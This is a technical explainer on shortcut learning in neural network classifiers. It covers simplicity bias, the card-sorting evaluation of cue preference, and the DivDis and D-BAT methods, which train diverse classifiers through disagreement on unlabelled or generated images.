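# Reducing reliance on shortcut cues with generated counterfactual images and ensemble disagreement

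## Shortcut cues and why the training labels cannot rule them out

An image classifier assigns each image to one of several classes. Researchers usually build one by training a neural network on images labeled with the correct class, adjusting the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until its answers match the labels. This procedure does not specify which property of an image the network should use. If the ducks in the training photographs nearly always sit on water, a network can score well by detecting water, and it will then miss a duck in a farmyard. This is called shortcut learning. The intended cue is the property that defines the task and keeps predicting the label when conditions change, which here is the bird itself. A shortcut cue is an easily learned property that predicts the label in the training data but not where people want to use the classifier.

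Animals also rely on shortcut cues. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) describes rats that learned to run a maze, apparently by distinguishing subtle differences in colour. This was surprising because rats have only crude colour vision. Once the experimenters controlled for smell, the rats could no longer do it.

Suppose that every heart in a small set of drawings is green, every square is red, and the drawings are labelled by shape, with class 1 for hearts and class 2 for squares. Shape is the intended cue and colour is the shortcut. A classifier that assigns class 1 to anything heart-shaped and one that assigns it to anything green are both right on every training image. Training lowers a loss, which measures how far a classifier's outputs are from the labels, and the two classifiers have the same loss if they are equally confident.

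| Image | In the training set? | Class by shape | Class by colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green heart | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Red square | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| Red heart | No | 1 | 2 |
| Green square | No | 2 | 1 |

Red hearts and green squares are cue-conflict examples, inputs on which the cues point to different labels. The training set contains none, so it does not constrain how a classifier labels them. Each can receive either of two labels, so four rules fit the training data perfectly: shape, colour, "heart or green", and "heart and green". Data are underspecified when several classifiers fit them equally well but behave differently on new inputs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) treat underspecification as a general problem for the field in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. The heart-and-square set is an extreme case because the shortcut cue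 and the intended cue are completely correlated, meaning they always occur together.

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) explain this in terms of parameters. Parameter settings that classify every drawing by colour solve the training set, and so do settings that classify every drawing by shape. No setting can do both, because the two rules give a red heart different labels. Something other than the training labels must therefore determine which solution training reaches.

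### Why training takes the easier cue

Which cue a model learns depends mostly on simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to arrive at simple rules when they are sufficient. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines the simplicity of a cue by the smallest number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs in order to classify as well as that cue allows. A cue that separates the classes with one piece is simpler than a cue whose values alternate between the classes in five bands, which needs four.

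One dataset from Shah and colleagues stacks two pictures on top of each other. Images in class one show a handwritten zero and a car, and images in class two show a handwritten one and a truck, so either half is enough to identify the class. To test which half a trained network used, they shuffled the digits among the test images and left the vehicles in place, then did the reverse. Shuffling the digits reduced the network's ability to separate the classes to chance, while shuffling the vehicles left it perfect, which showed that the network had ignored the vehicles. In synthetic data, networks preferred the simple cue even when it predicted the label less well than the complex ones. Shah and colleagues designed these datasets to bring out the effect, and they conjecture that it extends to natural images.

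More data of the same kind will not cure it, and a 2026 account of simplicity bias makes clear why. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a trained network as the shortest description of its training labels. For a rule $p$ and $N$ training examples, the quantity to minimise is

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to write down the rule and $D(p)$ is the average number of bits per label that the rule wastes through imperfect prediction. A simple colour rule wins while $N$ is small. If colour sometimes fails, its waste accumulates, and the shape rule becomes the cheaper description once

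$$N > \frac{L(\text{shape}) - L(\text{colour})}{D(\text{colour}) - D(\text{shape})}.$$

In a hypothetical example, a shape rule that needs 1,000 more bits but saves a tenth of a bit per label makes up the difference after 10,000 images. When colour is completely correlated with the label, however, it predicts every label, both values of $D$ are zero, and no number of images is enough. This account describes an idealised learner, but Marty and colleagues report that networks trained on coloured digits change cues along the path it predicts.

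It does not explain why gradient training, which moves parameters in small steps and does not use description lengths, learns the easy cue first. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyzes this for a small network. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, all +1 or −1. The class depends on whether the first two numbers are equal or different (the exclusive-or function), so neither number alone predicts the class. The third number is the shortcut and matches the class in all but a share $\lambda$ of the inputs. The remaining numbers are noise. The network has one hidden layer and is trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), using a fresh batch of examples for each step.

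In the early steps, the weights on both cues compound at about the same rate. Each step also adds a small fixed amount, which is smaller for the exclusive-or cue by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$, so the shortcut weights get ahead and compounding preserves their lead. Once the shortcut weights are large, the network classifies nearly every training example correctly and with confidence. Such examples contribute almost nothing to the next step, so the growth of the exclusive-or weights falls off exponentially as confidence rises. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, as $d$ increases, accuracy tends to 1 on inputs where the shortcut agrees with the class and to 0 where it does not, even with enough data to learn the exclusive-or function if the shortcut were absent.

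The proof requires near-complete correlation, with $\lambda$ much smaller than $1/\log d$. Hearts and squares are the extreme case, with $\lambda = 0$. In simulations where exceptions are more common, the exclusive-or cue can eventually overtake the shortcut, though the shortcut remains in separate hidden units.

Theories disagree about SGD. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) concludes that steps computed from small batches favour the intended cue, while steps computed from the whole dataset favour the shortcut. But its analysis assumes that the network already contains one subnetwork for each cue. When the cues are almost completely correlated, the subnetwork for the intended cue barely develops, so LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis fits data like the hearts and squares better.

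Which cue counts as "easy" also depends on the definition of simplicity and on the training method. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists several notions of simplicity in the literature that are not equivalent. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) compared SGD with Muon, a newer method for computing parameter updates. They added one bright pixel to each handwritten digit, at a position that gave away the class, and then tested on images where the pixel belonged to a different digit. The network trained with SGD classified these images by the digit more often than by the pixel, while the reverse was true of the network trained with Muon. They attribute this to SGD picking up cues one after another in order of strength, while Muon picks them up together. When they made the pixel brighter, it became the stronger cue, and Muon then did better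 than SGD at recognising digits without the pixel.

### The card-sorting test

To test which cue a network prefers, Scimeca and colleagues adapted the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test from neuropsychology. As *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) describes it, a participant matches a card to one of four others by shape, colour or number, without being told which rule applies. After a run of correct answers, the rule changes without notice. The machine learning version drops the feedback and the rule change but keeps the idea that several rules fit what the learner has seen. It works as follows.

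1. Choose $K$ cues and give each of them $L$ possible values. For the hearts and squares, $K = 2$ and $L = 2$.
2. Pair value $i$ of every cue with class $i$, and train only on images in which all $K$ cues indicate the same class. The authors call this the diagonal set, because in a grid with colours along one side and shapes along the other these images occupy the diagonal.
3. Assemble test images with every combination of values. Label the same images $K$ times, once by colour, once by shape, and so on through the cues.
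4. Measure the network's accuracy under each labelling.

Write $c = (c_1, \dots, c_K)$ for one combination of cue values and $x_c$ for an image that shows it. There are $L^K$ combinations, and the accuracy of a network $f$ for cue $k$ is the average, over all of them, of the probability that its answer matches the value of that cue:

$$A_k(f) = L^{-K} \sum_{c} P\big(f(x_c) = c_k\big).$$

A network scores 100% for one cue only if it follows that cue on every combination, and it then scores exactly $1/L$ for every other cue. This is because every colour occurs equally often with every shape in the test images, so an answer based on colour matches the shape label one time in $L$. In the table above, the colour classifier's answer matches the colour label in all four rows and the shape label in two.

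That 50% can be misleading because it includes the training combinations, on which all rules give the same answer. Other experiments build the $K$ test sets only from cue-conflict examples, where the colour classifier scores zero for shape. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2023) uses one such set per cue and assigns each network to the cue for which its accuracy is highest. This makes it easy to count the networks that favour each cue, but it doesn't distinguish a network whose accuracy is only slightly higher for one cue from a network that uses that cue exclusively.

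The original experiments compared a plain feed-forward network, a convolutional network (ResNet20) and a vision transformer, each trained from 10 random starting points. On drawings of simple shapes with four cues and three classes, all three networks used colour, with accuracy near 100% under the colour labelling. The feed-forward network and the transformer scored 33.3% on the remaining cues, as expected if they used only colour. ResNet20 also picked up some scale, shape and orientation, in that order. On photographs of faces, the preference was milder but again had a stable order, with ethnicity first, then gender, then age. When colour was left out of the matched cues, the networks relied on scale instead, and when ethnicity was left out, they relied on gender.

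The face results also expose a limit of the method, which can detect only the cues that an experimenter has thought to vary. None of the three labelled cues accounted for the networks' accuracy on images like those in training, so the authors suspect that the networks used another shortcut that nobody had labelled.

### Why ordinary ensembles do not help

Many classifiers fit the training set, but training several together as an ensemble does not ensure that they rely on different cues. Ensemble members usually differ in their initial random parameters or their architecture. In the card-sorting experiments, neither variation changed the order of cues under complete correlation. In the later study of diffusion counterfactuals, all 100 convolutional networks in an ensemble trained with no added pressure to differ relied on colour. Shah and colleagues also found ordinary ensembles ineffective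 on their datasets.

The card-sorting study suggests that networks prefer some cues because they are simpler. As a rough measure of each cue's complexity, the study tested how large a network must be to memorise the drawings' labels for that cue. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600, while even the largest network tried, with 273,000, could not memorise the orientation labels. The cues that needed fewer parameters were also the ones networks preferred. According to earlier theoretical work that the study draws on, the probability that randomly chosen parameters implement a given function falls exponentially with the function's complexity, so simple rules fill most of the parameter space.

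They first trained a network to use shape by giving it all combinations with shape labels. Then they shifted its parameters by a random amount and retrained it on the diagonal set. With larger shifts, the retrained network moved towards using colour. Networks that started from the colour solution kept using colour even after large shifts. Training from many random starting points therefore samples repeatedly from the same distribution of solutions, which favours colour. As an invented example, if one run in a thousand ended up using shape, an ensemble of 100 networks would contain a shape classifier about one time in ten, and a majority vote would still follow colour.

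When the training data include some examples that conflict with the shortcut, networks can differ in whether they learn the true rule. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained small transformers to decide whether the sum of five integers is odd or even, with the parity of the largest integer as the shortcut. When the shortcut was right in 90% of the training examples, 23 of 30 two-layer networks with two attention heads learned the true rule at some point in training and 7 did not, although only the random seed differed. One-layer networks with a single head never learned it at that setting. A varied ensemble can thus arise by chance, provided that the network has enough capacity and the training data contain some evidence against the shortcut, unlike the heart-and-square set.

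### What counts as extra information

If neither the labels nor random variation separates shape from colour, something else must separate them. Research papers often describe a method as working without extra labels, but this can mean different things.

It may mean that the method needs no group labels, which record the value of the shortcut cue for each training example. Many established remedies depend on these labels, for instance to give more weight to the few examples that break the pattern, but they are often hard or impossible to get. Group labels would not make reweighting work for the hearts and squares, because every heart is green, which leaves no red hearts to give more weight to.

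A method may instead use new images without labels. Someone collects more drawings, including some red hearts, and the method uses how several classifiers respond to them. This saves the cost of annotation but still requires extra information, because someone has to find a collection in which colour and shape do not always occur together, and that collection is itself evidence that they can vary separately.

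The most demanding claim is that a method needs no new data. DiffDiv, which Scimeca and colleagues propose in their study of diffusion counterfactuals, is designed to meet this standard. It gets its unlabelled images from a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into images like those it saw in training. The diffusion model is trained on the same fully correlated images as the classifiers, so whatever separates colour from shape must therefore come from the way it generalises. With any of these methods, a researcher who uses a handful of labelled red hearts to choose the final classifier or tune a setting is using extra labels, even if the training uses none.

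The word "counterfactual" has two senses in this field. DiffDiv uses it for the images it generates, which show new combinations of features, such as a red heart that the model draws from noise without starting from an existing image. Other work uses it for an edit of a given image, such as a green heart recoloured red with its size, position and tilt preserved. An edit can test a single classifier directly, because if the classifier's answer changes when only the colour has changed, it was using colour. A red heart drawn from noise has no original for comparison, but two classifiers can still give different answers to it, which is all that training by disagreement needs. The heart drawn from noise also comes with no label, whereas the edited heart keeps its original label if the edit doesn't change its shape.

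## Classifier heads trained to make independent predictions (DivDis)

DivDis trains several classifiers on the same labelled images and uses a second, unlabelled set to push them towards different cues. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, designed it for underspecified data, which different classifiers can fit equally well. Ordinary training returns one of these classifiers without indicating that others exist. DivDis aims to produce several, and someone then supplies a little extra information to choose between them. The unlabelled images come from the setting where the classifier will be used. They are most useful if some are cue-conflict examples, such as a cow in the desert when every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand.

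### Near-optimal classifiers

Let $\mathcal{F}$ be all the classifiers that a given network can represent, and let $R(f)$ be the risk of a classifier $f$, meaning its average loss on images from the same source as the labelled data. The near-optimal set contains every classifier whose risk is at most some small number $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : R(f) \le \varepsilon \}.$$

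For the hearts and squares, this set contains both the shape classifier and the colour classifier.

The near-optimal set is far too large to search, since its members can differ on any possible input. Lee and colleagues therefore compare classifiers only on a fixed unlabelled set $D$, treating two as equivalent if they predict the same class for every image in $D$. With two classes and $n$ unlabelled images, there are at most $2^n$ distinct patterns of predictions, so ten images give at most 1,024.

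This simplification ignores any difference between classifiers that does not affect their predictions on $D$. If $D$ held only green hearts and red squares, the shape and colour classifiers would count as the same. The method therefore assumes that the unlabelled images mix the same kinds of image as the labelled data in different proportions, so that combinations rare or missing in training appear. Lee and colleagues list the need for such a collection as a limitation.

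### The training objective

The number of patterns doubles with each added image, so nobody can list them all. DivDis looks for a few that differ in a useful way. Its classifiers are heads, which are small output layers on one shared network. Gradient training adjusts the heads and the network together. Each step processes one batch of labelled images and one batch from the disagreement set, the unlabelled images on which the heads should differ, so it takes about twice the time and memory of an ordinary training step.

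On the labelled batch, every head has the usual cross-entropy loss, which is low when the head gives a high probability to the correct class. On the unlabelled batch, the loss includes the mutual information between each pair of heads, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. Write $p(a,b)$ for the share of unlabelled images on which head $i$ answers $a$ and head $j$ answers $b$, and $p_i(a)$ and $p_j(b)$ for how often each head gives each answer on its own. The mutual information is

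$$I(f_i, f_j) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log \frac{p(a,b)}{p_i(a)\,p_j(b)}.$$

The heads output probabilities, so the program estimates $p(a,b)$ by multiplying the two heads' probabilities on each image and averaging the products over the batch. The loss therefore depends on the heads' joint predictions across the batch and does not require them to differ on any particular image.

Suppose two heads each assign half of the unlabelled images to class 1 and the other half to class 2, with full confidence. Three cases show how the loss behaves.

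| Relation between the heads | Both answer 1 | Both answer 2 | First 1, second 2 | First 2, second 1 | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always agree | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Always differ | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.693 |
| Independent | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

If the heads were independent, each combination would have probability $1/2 \times 1/2 = 1/4$. When they always agree, two combinations occur, each with probability 1/2, and the sum is

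$$2 \times \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{1/2}{1/4} = \log 2 \approx 0.693 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms. The calculation for heads that always differ is the same, with the other two combinations. In between, the loss falls quickly: heads that agree on three-quarters of the images have a mutual information of only 0.131.

Lee and colleagues trained the heads to be independent rather than to disagree, because two classifiers can give different answers while using the same cue. For example, a second head that always gives the opposite answer to the colour classifier on the unlabelled images still depends on colour. The mutual information penalty is as high for this pair as for two identical heads, because each head's answer determines the other's. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) introduced a related method, D-BAT, that instead rewards opposite answers.

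In the hearts and squares example, four rules fit the training set: shape, colour, "heart or green", and "heart and green". When all four combinations of shape and colour are equally common in the disagreement set, shape and colour are the only two of these rules that are independent of each other. Their mutual information is zero, compared with 0.085 for "heart or green" and "heart and green", and 0.216 for either of those paired with shape or colour. The independence loss is therefore lowest when one head uses shape and the other uses colour.

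That result depends on the mix of images. If the disagreement set held only red hearts and green squares, the shape and colour classifiers' predictions would always differ, and their loss would be as high as if they always agreed. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that DivDis works best when the shortcut cue gives the right answer on half of the unlabelled images.

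A head can also become independent in a useless way. If it answers class 1 for every unlabelled image, its answers reveal nothing about any other head's, and the mutual information is zero. The rule "heart or green" does this on a set of red hearts and green squares. To prevent it, Lee and colleagues add an optional term that compares how often a head gives each answer with a chosen distribution $q$:

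$$B(f_i) = \sum_a p_i(a)\,\log\frac{p_i(a)}{q(a)}.$$

If $q$ gives each of two classes a probability of one half, a head that always gives the same answer incurs a penalty of $\log 2$, while a balanced head incurs none. The user has to choose $q$, or can take it from the labelled data if the classes are about equally common in both sets. The full objective is

$$\sum_i \mathrm{CE}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I(f_i, f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i B(f_i),$$

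where $\mathrm{CE}$ is the cross-entropy on the labelled images and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the other two terms.

Neither of the terms for unlabelled images requires a head to make confident predictions. If two heads give every unlabelled image a 50% probability for each class, each combination again has an average probability of one quarter. The mutual information is then zero and the answers are balanced, although neither head's predictions follow a cue on those images. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) criticises DivDis for having no term that discourages uncertain answers, and reports that its accuracy across the cues is relatively poor on realistic datasets.

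### Choosing a head after training

After the first stage, all the heads fit the labelled images but make different predictions on the unlabelled ones. These images and labels do not show which head uses the intended cue, so the second stage, disambiguation, needs additional information. Lee and colleagues describe three ways to supply it.

The most economical is to label the images on which the heads differ most. For each unlabelled image $x$, the program adds up the distances between the heads' predictions,

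$$\sum_{i \neq j} |f_i(x) - f_j(x)|,$$

and a person labels the $m$ images with the largest totals. The head with the highest accuracy on these images becomes the final classifier. With two heads and two classes, a single label can decide the matter, because exactly one head is right whenever they give different answers. For the hearts and squares, someone would be shown a red heart and asked for its class. That label is precisely the evidence that the training set lacked.

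Another option is to label unlabelled images at random. People can do this before training, since the choice of images does not depend on the heads, but they will spend some labels on images where the heads agree. Lee and colleagues prove that the best of $N$ heads will win with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of random labels is

$$m = \frac{2\,(\log 2N + \log (1/\delta))}{\Delta^2},$$

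where $\Delta$ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the second best. For two heads whose error rates differ by 25 percentage points, 95% certainty takes about 140 labels. A difference of 50 points reduces this to about 35. These figures are guarantees for the worst case, and fewer labels often suffice. On the stacked digits and vehicles that Shah and colleagues designed, one label was enough when the program picked the image, and 32 were enough when it picked images at random.

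The last option uses no labels from the new setting. It uses Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the parts of an image that most influenced a head's answer. On one training image of a digit and a vehicle, one head's map highlighted the digit and the other's highlighted the vehicle. Someone who knows that the task is to recognise vehicles can then pick the second head. This choice relies on the person's knowledge of the task, although existing annotations of the object's location could replace it. The approach works best when the cues occupy different parts of the image. A heart's shape and colour occupy the same pixels, so the maps for a shape classifier and a colour classifier could look much alike.

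All three options choose among finished heads, so if no head has learned the intended cue, they can only identify the least bad one.

### Tests on artificial data

Lee and colleagues ran their experiments in 2022 and early 2023 and compared DivDis with methods available then. Unless stated otherwise, they used two heads and chose between them with 16 labels on the images where the heads differed most.

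The simplest task uses points in a square. In the labelled data, one class fills the upper left quarter and the other fills the lower right quarter, so horizontal and vertical position each predict the label perfectly. The unlabelled points fill the whole square, and their true class depends only on horizontal position. Ordinary training drew a diagonal boundary, which combines the two cues and classifies three-quarters of the square correctly.

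The two DivDis heads also started close to this diagonal. They separated after about 100 training steps, and one came to use horizontal position while the other used vertical position. With 20 heads, each restricted to a straight boundary, the boundaries spanned the whole range that fits the labelled points. DivDis still found both cues when Lee and colleagues added noise to the horizontal positions, which made the true rule harder to learn and meant that it no longer fit the labelled points perfectly.

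The stacked digits and vehicles are a harder test because a model trained in the ordinary way ignores the vehicles. For the unlabelled set, Lee and colleagues paired digits and vehicles at random, which makes the two cues independent, the condition that the mutual-information loss favours. On these images, the ordinary model recognised vehicles no better than chance, while the chosen DivDis head was right more than 75% of the time. The advantage shrank as they added randomly paired images to the labelled set, and disappeared once the labelled images had the same mix as the unlabelled ones.

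Two heads can represent only two rules, but real images may contain more than two predictive cues. To test this, Lee and colleagues used collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a CIFAR photograph of an object. All four predicted the label in training. For each cue, they compared the accuracy of the most accurate head with an upper bound, where chance accuracy was 50%.

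| Cue | Two heads | Four heads | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 98.1% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| House number | 66.5% | 75.1% | 89.7% |
| Clothing | 62.5% | 66.1% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR object | 51.5% | 53.4% | 68.7% |

Four heads did better than two on every cue, and Lee and colleagues stress that the number of heads should match the number of cues, though in practice nobody knows that number beforehand. Even with four heads, accuracy on the hardest cue stayed close to chance, with less than a fifth of the possible improvement. An earlier method by Teney and colleagues, which trains separate networks to respond to different parts of the input, reached 58.4% on the CIFAR objects with 16 networks and about 54,000 parameters, compared with 3,500 parameters for the four heads. When its networks shared most of their parameters, as the DivDis heads do, it learned only the digits.

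### Tests on photographs and text

Three common benchmarks test the method on more realistic data. Waterbirds contains photographs of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities labelled with 40 attributes. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words such as "never" are a shortcut for contradiction.

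The original datasets contain some examples where the shortcut predicts the wrong label. Lee and colleagues removed these from the labelled data, so that the shortcut and label were perfectly correlated, and left the target data unchanged. The table gives worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and shortcut value where a classifier does worst. Group DRO is an established remedy that gives more weight to the groups on which a network performs worst.

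| Task | Shortcut cue | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: type of bird | Background | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| CelebA: mouth slightly open | Lipstick | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| CelebA: "attractive" | Smiling | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| CelebA: wavy hair | High cheekbones | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| CelebA: heavy makeup | Big lips | 23.0% | 21.7% | 73.5% |
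| MultiNLI: relation between sentences | Negation words | 22.8% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

The Waterbirds result is the clearest. After ordinary training, the network got only 7% right in its worst group, as expected if it mostly followed the background. DivDis averaged 87.6%, about five points above its worst group, so the background had much less influence on the chosen head. On the "attractive" task, the gap between its average and worst-group accuracy was 11 points. Wavy hair is an exception, as DivDis did worse there than Group DRO and even ordinary training.

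These comparisons put the older methods at a disadvantage. Group DRO needs labelled examples that conflict with the shortcut, and the modified training sets have none. DivDis also had unlabelled target images and 16 target labels. The results show that this extra information can be very valuable when the shortcut and the label are completely correlated, but they do not show how well another method would use it.

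The term that balances a head's answers contributed to some of the gains. Removing it lowered worst-group accuracy to 77.5% on Waterbirds, 67.6% on MultiNLI and 67.4% for heavy makeup, but made almost no difference on the first two CelebA tasks in the table.

The choice of network also matters. Benoit and colleagues repeated the completely correlated Waterbirds test with networks that had been pretrained on other images in different ways. With the second-best network, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of only 49.4%, even though they always kept the better head. Using five heads instead of two did not improve this accuracy.

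Lee and colleagues also tested the original Waterbirds and CelebA datasets, in which the correlation is incomplete. Of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds, 240 show a bird on the "wrong" background. They mainly wanted to know how much information a user needs to set the method's weights, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. Many methods that train without group labels still use them for tuning, because researchers choose the settings with the best worst-group accuracy on held-out data.

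| Dataset and method | Settings chosen by worst-group accuracy | Settings chosen by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% |
| Waterbirds, DivDis | 85.6% | 81.0% |
| CelebA, JTT | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| CelebA, DivDis | 55.0% | 55.0% |

The figures are again worst-group accuracies. JTT ("Just Train Twice") trains a network, then trains another with more weight on the examples the first one got wrong. When group labels were available for choosing the settings, JTT did slightly better than DivDis on Waterbirds and much better on CelebA. Without them, JTT's accuracy dropped sharply, while DivDis's changed little. The advantage of DivDis on these datasets is that it depends less on group labels for tuning, but its 55% on CelebA is much lower than JTT's accuracy with those labels.

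On both datasets, settings that gave high accuracy on held-out labelled images from the training source also tended to give high worst-group accuracy on the target images. Lee and colleagues conclude that users can tune DivDis with ordinary labelled data. This conclusion is less convincing when the correlation is complete, because a shape classifier and a colour classifier are then equally accurate on all images from the training source. Held-out accuracy could rule out settings that stop the heads from fitting the labels, but could not show whether the heads had found different cues. Daniels and colleagues also object that DivDis has no principled way to choose its settings or decide when to stop training.

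Camelyon17 is one of two medical datasets that come closer to real use. It contains small images of lymph node tissue from several hospitals, and the task is to recognise tumours in images from hospitals that supplied no labelled training data. DivDis, which had unlabelled images from the new hospitals, reached 90.4% accuracy, and a later method by Teney and colleagues reached 82.5%. The benchmark does not isolate a particular shortcut, so it is unclear from the higher accuracy which cues the chosen head used.

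The chest X-ray experiment has a known shortcut. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a thin tube called a chest drain, and many of the X-rays labelled with the condition show one. A network can detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung and then do worse on untreated patients, the ones who need a diagnosis. Lee and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. They compared DivDis with ordinary training and with pseudo-labelling, which trains a network on its own predictions for unlabelled images.

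| Method | AUC, patients with a drain | AUC, patients without a drain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.904 | 0.717 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 0.904 | 0.721 |
| DivDis | 0.902 | 0.737 |

The improvement for patients without a drain is small, and a gap of 0.165 between the two groups remains. Pseudo-labelling gained only 0.004 over ordinary training, which suggests that most of the improvement came from making the heads differ rather than from seeing more images. However, Lee and colleagues selected the unlabelled X-rays so that half showed a drain. This required knowing which images contained drains, so the experiment used information about the shortcut cue even though it did not train the heads on drain labels.

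## Classifiers trained one after another to contradict each other (D-BAT)

*Agree to Disagree*, by Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, introduced D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training) at about the same time as DivDis appeared. DivDis makes the heads' predictions independent across a whole batch, whereas D-BAT makes classifiers contradict each other image by image. D-BAT first trains one classifier in the ordinary way, then trains a second to match the labels on the labelled images while contradicting the first on a disagreement set. If the first classifier sorts the hearts and squares by colour, the second has to put a red heart with the hearts and a green square with the squares.

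### A bound on the error on new images

The argument for contradiction starts from the worst case. Suppose someone has trained a classifier $h_1$ and wants to know its error on new images that nobody has labelled. Let $E(h, h')$ be the share of the new images on which $h$ and $h'$ give different answers, and let $\mathcal{H}_t$ be the set of classifiers that fit the training data as well as possible. Pagliardini and colleagues assume that at least one member of this set, $h^*$, also labels the new images correctly. The error of $h_1$ is then its disagreement with $h^*$, which cannot exceed its largest disagreement with any member of the set:

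$$E(h_1, h^*) \le \max_{h \in \mathcal{H}_t} E(h_1, h).$$

Nobody knows $h^*$, but the right-hand side needs no labels for the new images.

In the hearts and squares example, suppose that $h_1$ is the colour classifier and that all four combinations of shape and colour are equally common among the new drawings. Among the other rules that fit the training set, "heart or green" differs from colour only on red hearts, and "heart and green" differs only on green squares, so each differs on a quarter of the drawings. Shape differs from colour on both groups, which make up half of the drawings, and no other rule that fits the training set differs on more. The colour classifier can therefore be wrong on at most 50% of the new drawings.

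Training the classifier that disagrees most with $h_1$, and keeping both, reduces the worst-case error. If one classifier uses colour and the other uses shape, the better of the two is wrong on at most 25% of the drawings, whichever of the four rules is correct.

The bound fails if no single classifier is right on both sets of images. For example, doctors at one hospital may label borderline tissue as tumour while doctors at another label it as healthy, so the same image needs different labels in the two places. Even when the bound holds, the measured disagreement may be smaller than the true error, because training finds some classifier that disagrees with $h_1$, not necessarily the one that disagrees most.

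### The agreement loss

The method replaces the search for the largest disagreement with a loss that penalises agreement. With two classes numbered 0 and 1, let $p_1(1)$ and $p_2(1)$ be the probabilities that the two classifiers give to class 1 for an unlabelled image. The loss for that image is

$$A = -\log\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1) + p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big).$$

The sum in brackets is the probability that the classifiers would disagree if each picked its answer at random according to its own probabilities. If the first classifier gives class 1 a probability of 0.9, the loss depends on the second classifier as follows.

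| Second classifier's probability for class 1 | Probability of different answers | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 1.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.20 |

The second classifier's loss is lower when it gives both classes equal probability than when it agrees with the first, and lower still when it confidently contradicts the first. When the first classifier gives class 1 a probability of 1, the loss becomes $-\log p_2(0)$, the ordinary cross-entropy for an image labelled 0. In effect, D-BAT then trains the second classifier on the unlabelled images with the first one's predictions reversed as labels. When the first classifier gives both classes equal probability, the sum is one half whatever the second one predicts, so the image has no effect on training.

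Training proceeds in this order:

1. Train the first network on the labelled images with the usual cross-entropy loss, then fix its parameters.
2. Start a second, separate network from random parameters.
3. At each step, take some labelled and some unlabelled images, and adjust the second network to reduce its cross-entropy on the former plus $\alpha A$ on the latter, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the disagreement.
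4. For a larger ensemble, train each further network against all the earlier ones, averaging the agreement loss over them.

The loss does not require training the networks in sequence. *Agree to Disagree* also describes training them together, and a later paper, *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024), writes the loss as an average over all pairs of ensemble members. But Pagliardini and colleagues found joint training unstable. In a task of classifying points in a plane, it produced two classifiers, both more complicated than the one ordinary training finds. Training in sequence keeps that simpler classifier, which is useful because nobody knows in advance whether the simple cue is the shortcut.

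With more than two classes, the method takes the class to which the new network gives the highest probability, groups all the others together as "not this class", and applies the same two-class formula. Suppose the new network's top class for an image is the digit 3, with probability 0.6, and the earlier network gives 3 a probability of 0.9. The probability of different answers is $0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.42$, and the loss is 0.87. With ten digits, however, a network that disagrees with a 3 can still choose any of nine others, so disagreement narrows down its prediction much less than it does with two classes.

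Pagliardini and colleagues prove that the method finds the second cue in a setting much like the hearts and squares. Each input has only two features, colour and shape, which always match in training. The first classifier uses colour, and the disagreement set contains only the two conflicting combinations, in equal numbers. The second classifier has to follow the training labels on green hearts and red squares and contradict the first classifier on red hearts and green squares, so it classifies by shape. The proof depends on the disagreement set containing new combinations of the features and on the input containing nothing else a classifier could use.

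### The earlier approach of making input gradients differ

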